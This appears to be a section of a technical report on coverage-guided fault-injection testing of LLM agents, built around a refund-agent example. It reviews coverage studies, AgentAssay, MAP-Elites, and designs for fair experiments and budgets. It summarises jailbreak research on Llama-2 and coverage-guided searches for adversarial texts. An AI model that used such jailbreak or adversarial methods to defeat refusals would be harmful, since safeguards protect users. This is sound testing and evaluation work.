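Reruns can show that a fault really causes a new signature, but not that mutating the fault will uncover failures. A search that keeps faults for their new signatures takes this for granted. The idea that coverage predicts failures combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Searches that cover more also find more failures.
- Faults that add coverage make better parents. Their descendants, the faults that the search creates by mutating them, uncover more new failures than the descendants of other faults.
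- A search guided by the signal finds more new failures than one that keeps faults at random, when both cost the same.

A keep rule needs evidence that it picks better parents, or that searches using it find more failures with the same resources. Most of the published evidence concerns only the association between coverage and failures. That association is no reason to keep a fault, because both numbers rise as a search runs longer. Suppose a search on the refund agent has found 15 signatures and two failures after 100 runs, and 40 signatures and six failures after 1,000. Both numbers would also have risen if the search had kept faults at random.

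### Coverage and bugs in ordinary software

Larger test suites tend to run more code and detect more bugs, so coverage can correlate with bug detection even if it provides no information beyond the number of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied 31,000 test suites for five Java systems, planting artificial bugs and measuring how many each suite detected (*Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, 2021). Once they controlled for the number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detected bugs was only low to moderate. The type of coverage made little difference (*Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, 2016). They concluded that coverage should not be a target for test quality (*Silent Success*, 2026).

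Other studies disagree about the strength of the link. According to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), Namin and Andrews found that coverage in C and C++ programs sometimes correlated with effectiveness after controlling for size. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues used the development history of two large systems and found a moderate correlation for one and a strong correlation for the other. Coverage probably carries some information of its own, but the amount seems to vary by program.

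How well coverage predicts failures also depends on what the tester compares. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports correlations between coverage and the detection of real bugs that stay below 0.5 across suites from all models and are typically below 0.2 among suites from the same model. The correlation is stronger between the models' average results. One explanation is that a better model writes tests that run more code and check the results more carefully, so coverage partly reflects which model wrote the tests. A keep rule selects among faults within one search, which is more like comparing suites from the same model.

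Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) found a similar problem with ranking fuzzers in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. Coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found, but ranking the fuzzers by coverage did not agree strongly with ranking them by bugs. For example, if four fuzzers cover 1,000, 5,000, 9,000 and 9,100 edges and find one, five, ten and eight bugs, the correlation is 0.98, but the fuzzer with the most coverage finds only the second-most bugs. For the same reason, a tester shouldn't choose between two agent searches by the number of signatures alone.

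The oracle also matters. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* reports that Zhang and Mesbah found a strong correlation between a test suite's effectiveness and its number of assertions, the statements that check a result. A search with a stronger oracle can report more failures without reaching any more of them, so FLARE's lead over its baselines was weak evidence about its coverage signal.

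These studies compare finished test suites or whole fuzzers, so they don't show whether an input that adds coverage is a better starting point for mutation. AFL's comparison on GNU patch included runs with and without coverage guidance, but it produced only one crash.

### Neuron coverage in language models

Research on neuron coverage comes closer to testing a keep rule. A neuron is a unit inside a neural network that outputs a number, its activation, for each input. The simplest form of neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation has exceeded a threshold at least once. Testers need access to the model's internals to measure this, which most commercial agents don't provide, but the designs and pitfalls of the experiments also apply to other coverage signals.

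*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse to write. The researchers first gave Llama-2-7b-chat four sets of 200 queries: ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests, and harmful requests with an added string designed to defeat the refusal. Activations in the network's last block formed separate clusters for normal answers, refusals and attacks. Coverage also differed between normal and jailbreak queries, and a detector based on the activations classified them with an average accuracy of 93.61 per cent.

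This shows that activations can separate known kinds of query. A fault search has no examples of the failures it is meant to find, so it can't build such a detector in advance. The added strings also look unlike ordinary text, so some of the difference in the clusters may come from their odd wording.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether new coverage comes with errors, using older open models such as BERT, T5 and Llama-2. For the classification tasks, they began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then added 5,000 slightly altered texts, which the model still classified correctly in one condition and misclassified in the other.

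One of their measures is strong activation coverage, the share of neurons that exceed the highest activation they reached on the training data. In models with the same general design as Llama-2, it rose by 21.8 percentage points with the harmless texts and 22.6 points with the misclassified ones. Across all measures, the average extra gain from errors was 0.32 per cent according to the abstract and 0.28 per cent according to a passage in the results. Nearly all the new coverage came from the texts being new. The measures were better at recognising variety than errors, ranking varied sets of texts above repetitive ones in 26 of 33 classification set-ups, and sets with more balanced categories above less balanced ones in 30 of 33.

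A coverage signal for agents could easily behave the same way, with harmless faults producing new signatures almost as often as harmful ones. It could still be useful, because a harmless fault can be a good parent from which the search generates new faults.

Ren and colleagues therefore also used coverage to guide a search. Starting from 1,000 texts, they replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words. They were looking for adversarial texts, which are altered versions that the model answers differently even though they should mean the same as the original. When a text fooled the model, they recorded it as a finding and removed it from the search. They returned other texts to the queue to be altered again if coverage had increased. They used simple neuron coverage, strong activation coverage and boundary coverage, which extends strong activation coverage by also counting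 activations below the lowest value from training.

| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Increase over random mutation |
|---|---|---|
| None, random mutation | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 1% |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 13% |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 14% |
| Any of the three | 2,045 | 29% |

The result for simple neuron coverage could easily be due to chance, but the combined guidance clearly outperformed random mutation. On text generation, it lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference text, by 10.65 per cent, compared with 7.11 per cent for random mutation.

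The unguided search may not be a fair baseline, though. Ren and colleagues describe it as random mutation of the initial texts and don't mention putting altered texts back into the queue. The guided search does put them back, so its later texts can contain several changes. Each further change is another chance to alter the model's answer, even if coverage doesn't help identify promising texts.

The order of the results fits this explanation. Simple neuron coverage was often nearly complete from the start, so it probably returned few texts to the queue. Boundary coverage can accept nearly every text that strong activation coverage accepts, as well as others. The combination accepts a text if any of the three measures rises. The searches whose rules were probably more permissive therefore found more adversarial texts. Ren and colleagues don't report how many texts each search kept. The algorithm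 as printed also measures coverage for a whole batch of variants at once, so one variant with new coverage can bring the rest of its batch into the queue. Comparing each search with one that returned the same number of texts at random would show how much the choice of texts contributed.

Two further problems matter for a search over faults. Every search found more adversarial texts than there were starting texts, so some of these must come from the same starting text, and the number of distinct weaknesses is unknown. The searches tested the same number of texts but took different amounts of time. On classification, the guided searches took about 97 to 265 seconds, and the paper reports no time for random mutation. With agents, giving guided and random search the same number of runs is nearly fair unless the coverage signal needs a judge model.

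The experiment is good evidence that mutating altered inputs again can help. Whether coverage picked the right ones is much less clear.

### AgentAssay's coverage claim

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing framework, makes the most explicit claim about agents. It measures coverage of tools, decision paths, states, boundary values and models, each as a number from 0 to 1. If *C*(*S*) is this set of five numbers for a test suite *S*, and *F*(*S*) is the number of distinct faults in the agent that the suite detects, the proposition is:

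*C*(*S*₁) ≥ *C*(*S*₂) in all five dimensions ⇒ E[*F*(*S*₁)] ≥ E[*F*(*S*₂)]

A test suite that covers at least as much on every measure should detect at least as many faults on average. AgentAssay therefore directs new tests at whichever measure is furthest below its target, and sends an agent for manual review if overall coverage is too low.

The proposition holds only under "mild regularity conditions on the fault distribution", which Bhardwaj doesn't spell out. It would hold for a single measure if, for example, every part of the behaviour that a suite can cover had the same 10 per cent chance of containing a fault, and covering a faulty part revealed the fault half the time. A suite that covered 30 parts would then reveal 30 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5 faults on average, while one that covered 20 would reveal 1.

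These conditions are hard to meet for an agent, because failures cluster in a few places and often depend on details that the coverage measure omits. Fifty varied refund requests without injected faults could score higher on all five measures than three requests that include Fault A, but only those three would reveal the double payment.

The appendix proves only that coverage doesn't fall as a suite grows, apart from temporary drops in path coverage, which isn't enough to prove the proposition. The number of faults detected doesn't fall either, because extra tests can't undo earlier findings. The proposition is therefore true when one suite contains the other, whatever the coverage measure. This is the effect of suite size that Inozemtseva and Holmes had to control for. The proof doesn't cover the difficult case of two suites with different tests.

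Bhardwaj refers to his experiments for validation, but they don't compare coverage with faults. The section he cites covers 5,250 runs across five models and three kinds of task. One of its seven configurations is called coverage analysis, but the results contain only token counts, costs, response times and whether trace collection succeeded.

The link between new coverage and new failures is still an assumption. A later experiment couldn't have tested it because the agents passed every time. AgentAssay reduced each run to a vector of features such as tool use and output length, and a statistical test on these vectors reported changes in behaviour with a detection power of 0.86, compared with zero for pass/fail testing. The vectors may well be sensitive, but without a deliberately planted change it is hard to tell sensitivity from false alarms. Bhardwaj says that experiments with planted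 regressions are in preparation.

### A fair test for faults

VeriGrey's ablation remains the closest test on agents, but it changed the keep rule and the allocation of mutations together. A test of the keep rule alone could work like this:

1. List the known failures. Run the agent without faults and with all the starting faults, and group the failures by what went wrong, such as "refund paid twice after a retry". Only failures outside this list count as new.
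2. Build a pool of mutated faults and run each one. Remove any that never acted.
3. Choose two groups of parents of the same size, one from the faults with new signatures and one at random from the whole pool.
4. Make the same number of descendants from each parent and run them. Don't let any descendant become a parent.
5. Apply the same oracle to every run and count the new failures in each group.

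The definition of a new failure must not depend on the signal. If the signal is a hash of the final database and the tester also counts every new hash among the failed runs as a new failure, the guided group has an unfair advantage. It is better to have a person group the failures without knowing which parents they came from.

Some failures will be unrelated to the fault. The tester should count only those that occur clearly more often in reruns with the fault than in an equal number of reruns without it.

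The groups should also contain the same mix of tasks and fault types. Hard tasks tend to produce both new signatures and failures for reasons unrelated to the fault. Persistent faults probably also produce both. Without matching, the signal might appear to work only because it selects hard tasks or severe faults, which the tester could have selected without the signal.

The mutations must also be equally well informed in both groups. If a language model writes them, it should be able to read the parent's trajectory for both groups or for neither.

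A random sample from the whole pool will include some faults with new signatures. If a quarter of the pool has them, about ten of 40 randomly chosen parents will too, which shrinks the difference between the groups. A random sample is the right comparison for deciding whether guidance beats random keeping. To find out whether new signatures mark better parents, the tester can compare faults with new signatures to faults whose signatures weren't new.

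### An invented result

Suppose each group has 40 parents with ten descendants each, so the tester runs 400 descendants per group. Descendants of the faults with new signatures produce 24 new failures, and descendants of the randomly kept faults produce 12. For simplicity, each failure is distinct and comes from a different descendant.

The rates are 6 and 3 per cent, and the pooled rate is 4.5 per cent. If the descendants were independent, the difference divided by its standard error would be

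*z* = (0.06 − 0.03) / √(0.045 × 0.955 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.05

If the groups were equally productive, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 4 per cent of the time. By the usual 5 per cent threshold, new coverage appears to predict new failures.

But descendants of the same parent are not independent. If a parent makes the refund agent retry a payment, several of its descendants may lead to failures in the same retry code. The strength of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation, ρ. With ten descendants per parent, it increases the variance by a factor of about 1 + 9ρ:

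| ρ | Equivalent number of independent descendants per group | *z* | Chance of such a difference if the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 2.05 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 276 | 1.70 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 211 | 1.48 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 143 | 1.22 | 22% |

Even a correlation slightly above 0.01 would bring *z* below 1.96, the 5 per cent threshold. The tester should therefore also look at how the failures are distributed across parents. If three parents account for 15 of the 24 failures, the other 37 produced only nine, and the result depends heavily on three faults.

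A permutation test doesn't require an estimate of ρ. The tester randomly reassigns the parents to the two groups many times, keeping each parent with its descendants, and recounts the distinct new failures each time. If parents were matched in pairs to balance tasks and fault types, the tester swaps labels only within pairs. The share of reassignments with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value. The test also works when several parents lead to the same failure, because each recount can remove duplicates. A parent chosen for both groups has to stay in both.

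A reliable answer takes more runs. If the true rates are 6 and 3 per cent and ρ is 0.1, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference requires about 1,415 descendants per group, or roughly 142 parents with ten descendants each. At two minutes a run, one worker would need almost four days to complete the 2,830 runs in both groups. Using more parents with fewer descendants each would reduce the number of runs; with five per parent, about 1,045 descendants per group would be enough.

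### The price of guidance

Even if faults with new signatures are better parents, a search guided by the signal may find fewer new failures than a random one in the same number of runs. Suppose the guided search reruns every new find, and the noise floor is 40 per cent. Each fault then takes about 2.6 runs on average, so 400 descendants take 1,040 runs and produce the same 24 new failures. A search that keeps faults at random doesn't need the reruns, so it can try 1,040 descendants in 1,040 runs and find about 31 new failures, even at its lower rate of 3 per cent.

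At a noise floor of 10 per cent, each fault takes at most about 1.4 runs if nearly all the reruns are due to noise. The guided search then needs about 560 runs to find its 24 failures, while the random search finds about 17 in as many runs. These figures leave out any new failures found during the reruns, and counting them would favour the guided search slightly.

Besides picking better parents, a signal can help by reducing repetition in the corpus. A random corpus may contain 20 timeouts that all lead to the same retry, and mutating them may repeatedly reveal the same failure. If the search uses the signal to keep only a few of these timeouts, it has more runs left for other behaviour, even if each parent is no more likely to have a failing descendant. Comparing individual parents can miss this benefit, so the tester also needs to run complete searches and count the distinct failures in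 each.

Each complete search counts as one observation, because its faults share an archive and one early find can influence everything after it. The tester can run five pairs of searches from fresh archives, each pair with one guided and one random search on the same tasks and starting faults. If the two methods are equally good and there are no ties, the guided search has about a 3 per cent chance of winning all five (0.5⁵). At 1,040 runs per search, the ten searches take 10,400 runs, or about two weeks on one worker at two minutes a run.

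## Combining signals within a budget

A guided search spends part of its budget on reruns to check whether results that look new really are. A second signal can reveal faults that the first one misses, but it also produces its own chance novelties, which trigger more reruns. The balance between these two effects depends on the rule that combines the signals.

### New values and new combinations

The simplest rule is to keep a fault if any signal has a new value. Suppose the noise floors are 16 per cent for tool calls, 3 for stored states, 2 for error handlers, 5 for plan changes and 15 for judge labels. If chance novelties are independent across signals, a fault with no effect has a 64.5 per cent probability (0.84 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.85) of producing no new values, so the search would wrongly keep 35.5 per cent of such faults. The rate is 16 per cent if the novelties overlap as much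 as possible and 41 per cent if they never coincide. The tester can estimate the actual rate from the fault-free runs.

Another rule keeps a fault if the combination of values is new. Each combination is a joint cell, and the number of cells multiplies with every signal:

| Signal added | Its values | Separate values so far | Joint cells so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Stored states | 6 | 18 | 72 |
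| Handlers | 5 | 23 | 360 |
| Plan changes | 4 | 27 | 1,440 |
| Three yes-or-no judge categories | 8 | 35 | 11,520 |

A search of 1,000 runs can fill at most 9 per cent of the 11,520 cells, so it may keep most of what it tries. A joint cell is new if any of its values is new. The joint rule therefore keeps everything the "any" rule keeps, plus new combinations of familiar values, so its noise floor can't be lower than the "any" rule's.

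Some of those mixtures are worth keeping. Suppose the corpus already contains two faults for a £50 order: Fault A, which makes the refund agent pay £45 twice, and Fault B, which makes it pay £50 once. A mutated fault that combines them makes the agent pay £50 twice. Each refund then equals the order total, as under Fault B, and the refunds together exceed it, as under Fault A. The corpus already contains both of these values, but not in the same run. A reasonable compromise is to join a few related values, such as these two or the fault type and the handler, and treat the rest separately.

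### Seven metrics on ordinary programs

Evidence on combining signals comes mainly from ordinary programs. *Be Sensitive and Collaborative* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2019) compares seven coverage metrics. It calls one metric more sensitive than another if it distinguishes every pair of inputs that the other does, and some pairs that the other doesn't. The least sensitive is branch coverage, which records edges as AFL does. Each of the other six adds function-call context, memory writes, all memory accesses, or the last two, four or eight branches.

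The main test used 205 programs from a DARPA contest, nearly all with a single planted vulnerability. For each metric, the researchers ran two copies of the fuzzer on each program for six hours, and repeated this ten times. With branch coverage, the fuzzer crashed about 89 programs on average. Adding the call context or recent branches raised the number, but adding memory writes or accesses lowered it because the fuzzer then kept too many inputs. On gif2png, a real image converter, the fuzzer kept 1,039 inputs and found four distinct crashes with branch coverage, compared with 151,008 inputs and three crashes with the memory-access metric.

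When a fuzzer keeps too many inputs, each gets few mutations or none. The same would happen in an agent search. With a budget of 1,000 mutations, 50 kept faults would get 20 each, but 300 would get only about three each. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem in VeriGrey by giving extra mutations to texts that led to new tools or transitions. A fault search could likewise give more mutations to faults that are new on several signals.

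Wang and colleagues also traced the sequence of inputs that led to each crash, which makes their study more relevant to rules for keeping inputs than most research on coverage and bugs. Searches guided by the call-context metric crashed 13 programs that searches guided by branch coverage did not. For nine of those programs, branch coverage would have discarded at least one input that led to the crash. Branch-coverage searches crashed six programs that call-context searches did not. The call-context metric would have kept every input that led to those crashes, so its searches probably missed them because of chance or lack of time.

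No metric was best everywhere. Together the seven crashed 110 programs, and five of the metrics each crashed at least one program that no other metric did. Even the memory-access metric, which crashed the fewest, was one of these five. The researchers then ran 14 copies of the fuzzer on each program in three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Programs crashed |
|---|---|
| All copies use branch coverage | 94 |
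| Two copies per metric, no exchange between metrics | 109 |
| Two copies per metric, inputs exchanged between metrics | 110 |

Using different metrics accounted for nearly all the gain. On nine other programs, the arrangement without exchange again beat branch coverage, while the arrangement with exchange gave mixed results and was sometimes worse than branch coverage alone. Those differences were not statistically significant.

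A fault search can compute all its signals from the same run, whereas separate searches would give five signals only 200 of 1,000 runs each. It can keep one corpus per signal and pick parents from each corpus in turn. A noisy signal may then fill its own corpus with useless faults, but that corpus still supplies only a fifth of the parents.

### One fault per cell

MAP-Elites limits the corpus more strictly, by keeping only the best candidate in each joint cell. In Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), the user chooses a performance score and a few features, and divides each feature into ranges to form a grid. For robot designs, the score could be speed, and the features height and weight. The algorithm places some random designs in the grid, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell and tests a mutated copy of its design. The copy enters the cell that matches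 its features if that cell is empty, or replaces the design there if it scores higher. According to Mouret's web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Meta used the method to find adversarial prompts for Llama 3.

A fault search would also need a score. The size of the fault, with smaller faults scoring higher, is more useful than the gap between the refund paid and the refund due, which is zero in every passing run. Suppose the search first garbles every reply from `find_order` and the agent hands the case to a person. If Fault C then leads to the same hand-over, a rule that accepts only new behaviour would reject it. MAP-Elites would replace the larger fault with Fault C, because Fault C disturbs only one call.

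Replacement can also remove a good parent. An early *Registered Report* on AFL's design found that relying on a fitness score alone did not help, and that novelty remained the best reason to keep an input. This result doesn't count directly against MAP-Elites, which uses both fitness and novelty. But as with any set of joint cells, the number of cells in its grid multiplies with each added dimension. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) call this exponential growth its main drawback in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*.

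Noise makes matters worse, because a candidate that scores well once by luck can occupy its cell indefinitely. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) compared several remedies on four simulated robot tasks, giving every method the same number of evaluations per generation. They then retested each archive's occupants 512 times to estimate their true quality. On one walking task, plain MAP-Elites did worse than a version that only generated random candidates. Plain MAP-Elites also tends to favour erratic candidates, which can land in several cells. In a fault search, these would be faults that merely make the agent's behaviour more random.

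Testing every candidate several times before admitting it worked surprisingly badly. With the smallest budget, it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully suggest that this is because the method rejects early robots, which walk unreliably but make useful parents.

Two other approaches did better:

- **Deep-Grid** keeps several candidates per cell and lets newcomers replace any of them, without retesting. It did best on three of the four tasks.
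- **Archive-sampling** admits a candidate after one test and retests the whole archive in every generation. On the hardest task, it and a close variant beat all other methods once the budget was large enough to use them.

These results are a reason not to require a repeat run before admitting every fault. A fault that affects the agent in one run out of ten may also be a useful parent. Retesting the whole corpus would take too many agent runs, but the search could admit such faults provisionally and rerun them only when it picks them as parents. It is uncertain whether this would help, since the robot experiments used 256 to 16,384 evaluations per generation. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) proposes Extract-ME as a "first guess" for new noisy tasks, but this method also comes from research on optimisation, not on testing agents.

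### AgentAssay's coverage score

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay combines its five coverage measures for a different purpose, which is to report how thorough a whole test suite is:

*C* = (*C*_tool, *C*_path, *C*_state, *C*_boundary, *C*_model)

Each coverage measure is a number from 0 to 1. All except state coverage are simple fractions. For example, model coverage is the fraction of intended language models that the tests have run.

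State coverage has no natural denominator, because an agent can reach endlessly many states. Bhardwaj therefore groups similar states, counts the distinct groups *n* that the tests have reached, and calculates

*C*_state = 1 − e^(−*n*/λ)

where λ is the number of groups he expects for this kind of agent. With λ = 50, reaching 50 groups gives 0.63 and reaching 100 gives 0.86. The first group adds 0.020, while the 101st adds less than 0.003. The tester has to estimate λ from earlier runs, so, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, the measure depends on a number that itself requires testing.

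The overall score is the geometric mean of the five values, which is the fifth root of their product. With values of 1.0 for tools, 0.43 for paths, 0.63 for states, 0.5 for boundaries and 0.2 for models, the score is 0.49, compared with an ordinary average of 0.55. The geometric mean penalises imbalance, and a single zero makes the score zero.

This property is sensible in a report, but it would ruin a keep rule. If the tests had not yet tried any boundary values, a run could reach ten new states and the score would stay at zero. A search that kept only faults that raised the score would then discard the fault used in that run. The state formula also gives less credit to later discoveries, although a new state in run 900 may be as good a starting point as one in run 9. A new path can temporarily lower the score. Model coverage can't change when the search mutates a fault. A single number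 also doesn't show what was new, so the tester doesn't know what to look for in a rerun.

A high coverage score may also be easy to reach. Hui and colleagues suggest that many current multi-agent applications are so simple that ordinary runs already satisfy basic behavioural coverage. For these applications, a search over environment faults would start near the maximum score, even if it had not yet tested any error handling.

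### A staged procedure

The signals differ greatly in what they cost, so a search can use the cheap ones on every run and save the judge for later:

1. Run the agent 20 times without a fault. Use these runs to choose the signatures and fill the archive.
2. Run each mutated fault once. Log the tool calls, state changes and handlers, and check that the fault acted. If the agent keeps a to-do list, record its plan changes too.
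3. Apply the oracle to every run and save any failure immediately, whether or not its signature is new.
4. If any of the logged signals is new, rerun the fault up to four times, and stop when the new value recurs.
5. Have the judge label the faults that survive. Give it the database changes along with the messages.
6. Have the judge also label a random 5 per cent of the runs that looked ordinary.

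The random sample in the last step is necessary because some behaviour, such as noticing bad data but using it anyway, may appear only in the messages, and such a run would otherwise never reach the judge. A label that appears only in the sample should trigger reruns, like any other apparently new behaviour.

The tester should store every trajectory. Bhardwaj points out that coverage analysis can use recorded runs without running the agent again. If the tester later thinks of a better database field or call bucket, they can recompute the archive from the logs, provided the logs contain the necessary data.

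### The cost of 1,000 faults

Bhardwaj puts the price of a run at about three cents in his own trials and $5 to $15 for complex runs, though he assumes the higher figure without measuring it. His trials used only about 1,600 tokens each. Even three cents may not be typical, since all 7,605 trials cost $227 but the average costs he lists for 5,250 of them imply a total of only about $6 for those trials. Another of his examples uses 15 cents for a run of a customer support agent.

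Suppose 50 of 1,000 mutated faults have a real effect that produces the same new signature every time, and the other 950 have no effect. The three logged signals together have a noise floor of about 20 per cent, as in the example above, spread over ten signatures with a 2 per cent chance each. After the first runs, all 50 faults with an effect and 190 of those without one look new, which makes 240. The signatures of the 50 recur in the first rerun, while the 190 take 3.9 reruns each on average, for a total of about 788 reruns. About 15 of the 190 survive by chance, which leaves 65 survivors. The judge labels these and 38 of the 760 ordinary runs.

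Judge prices vary by model and change often. The table uses a price of $3 per million input tokens and excludes the judge's output, which is short. A short trajectory has 1,600 tokens and a complex one has 100,000.

| Step | Amount | At $0.03 a run | At $5 a run | At $15 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-free runs | 20 runs | $0.60 | $100 | $300 |
| First run of each fault | 1,000 runs | $30 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
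| Reruns of apparent novelties | 788 runs | $24 | $3,940 | $11,820 |
| Judge | 103 trajectories | $0.50 | $31 | $31 |
| Total | | $55 | $9,071 | $27,151 |

The agent runs would cost about $271 at 15 cents each, and would take one worker two and a half days at two minutes each.

The judge accounts for a tiny part of the total cost. Even at ten times the assumed price, it would cost $310 in the complex cases. Labelling all 1,000 first runs would cost $300, or about 3 per cent of the $5-a-run total. Saving tokens is therefore a weak reason to use the judge sparingly when the agent is expensive.

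Wrong labels can cost much more. In the earlier example with 30 categories, about 26 per cent of runs got at least one wrong label, a rate that would affect 198 of the ordinary runs. If the search counted these as apparent novelties, they would trigger about 780 reruns, costing $3,900. The real number would be lower once some of the categories were in the archive. The tester can also check such a label on the existing trajectory before paying for another agent run.

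Reducing noise in the cheap signals also saves money. If coarser call signatures lowered the combined noise floor from 20 to 10 per cent, the search would need about 370 fewer reruns, saving $1,850 at $5 a run. This assumes that the coarser signatures still distinguish all 50 real effects. The estimate also doesn't show whether a random search would find more with the same $9,000. Establishing that requires a fair test of the signal.

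### The refund agent with all five signals

The table applies the procedure to the four faults, assuming that the agent responds in the most likely way in both the original run and the rerun. The archive contains only ordinary refunds.

| Signal | A: refund paid, timeout reported | B: outdated policy | C: malformed order data | D: short delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Keep, if the wrapper is below the retry code | Keep, if the log compares the refund with the order total | Keep: `find_order` twice in a row | Discard |
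| Stored state | Keep: refunds exceed the order total | Keep: refund equals the order total | Discard | Discard |
| Handlers, paired with the fault type | Keep: retry after a committed payment | Discard | Keep: parse failure | Discard |
| Plan changes | Discard | Discard | Keep, if the plan shows the second lookup | Discard |
| Judge labels | Keep, if the judge gets the database changes | Keep, if the judge gets the current policy | Keep: repeats a failed lookup | Discard |
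| Agent runs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost at $0.03 a run | $0.06 | $0.06 | $0.06 | $0.03 |
| Cost at $5 a run, with the judge | $10.30 | $10.30 | $10.30 | $5 |

The costs cover the whole procedure because the first three signals come from the same runs. Fault D costs $5 only if its run looks ordinary. At a 20 per cent noise floor, novelties that appear by chance raise its average cost to about $8.90.

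Stored state and handlers are enough to keep A, B and C and discard D. The call log would add information if the model repeated a lookup after a valid but incomplete reply. No handler would run and the database would stay the same, so the repeat would appear only in the call log.

The oracle catches Faults A and B on their first run because both leave a wrong refund in the database. It misses Fault C because the second lookup succeeds and the customer gets the right amount. Without a coverage signal, the search would discard Fault C and could not then mutate it into the more severe fault that garbles every reply.
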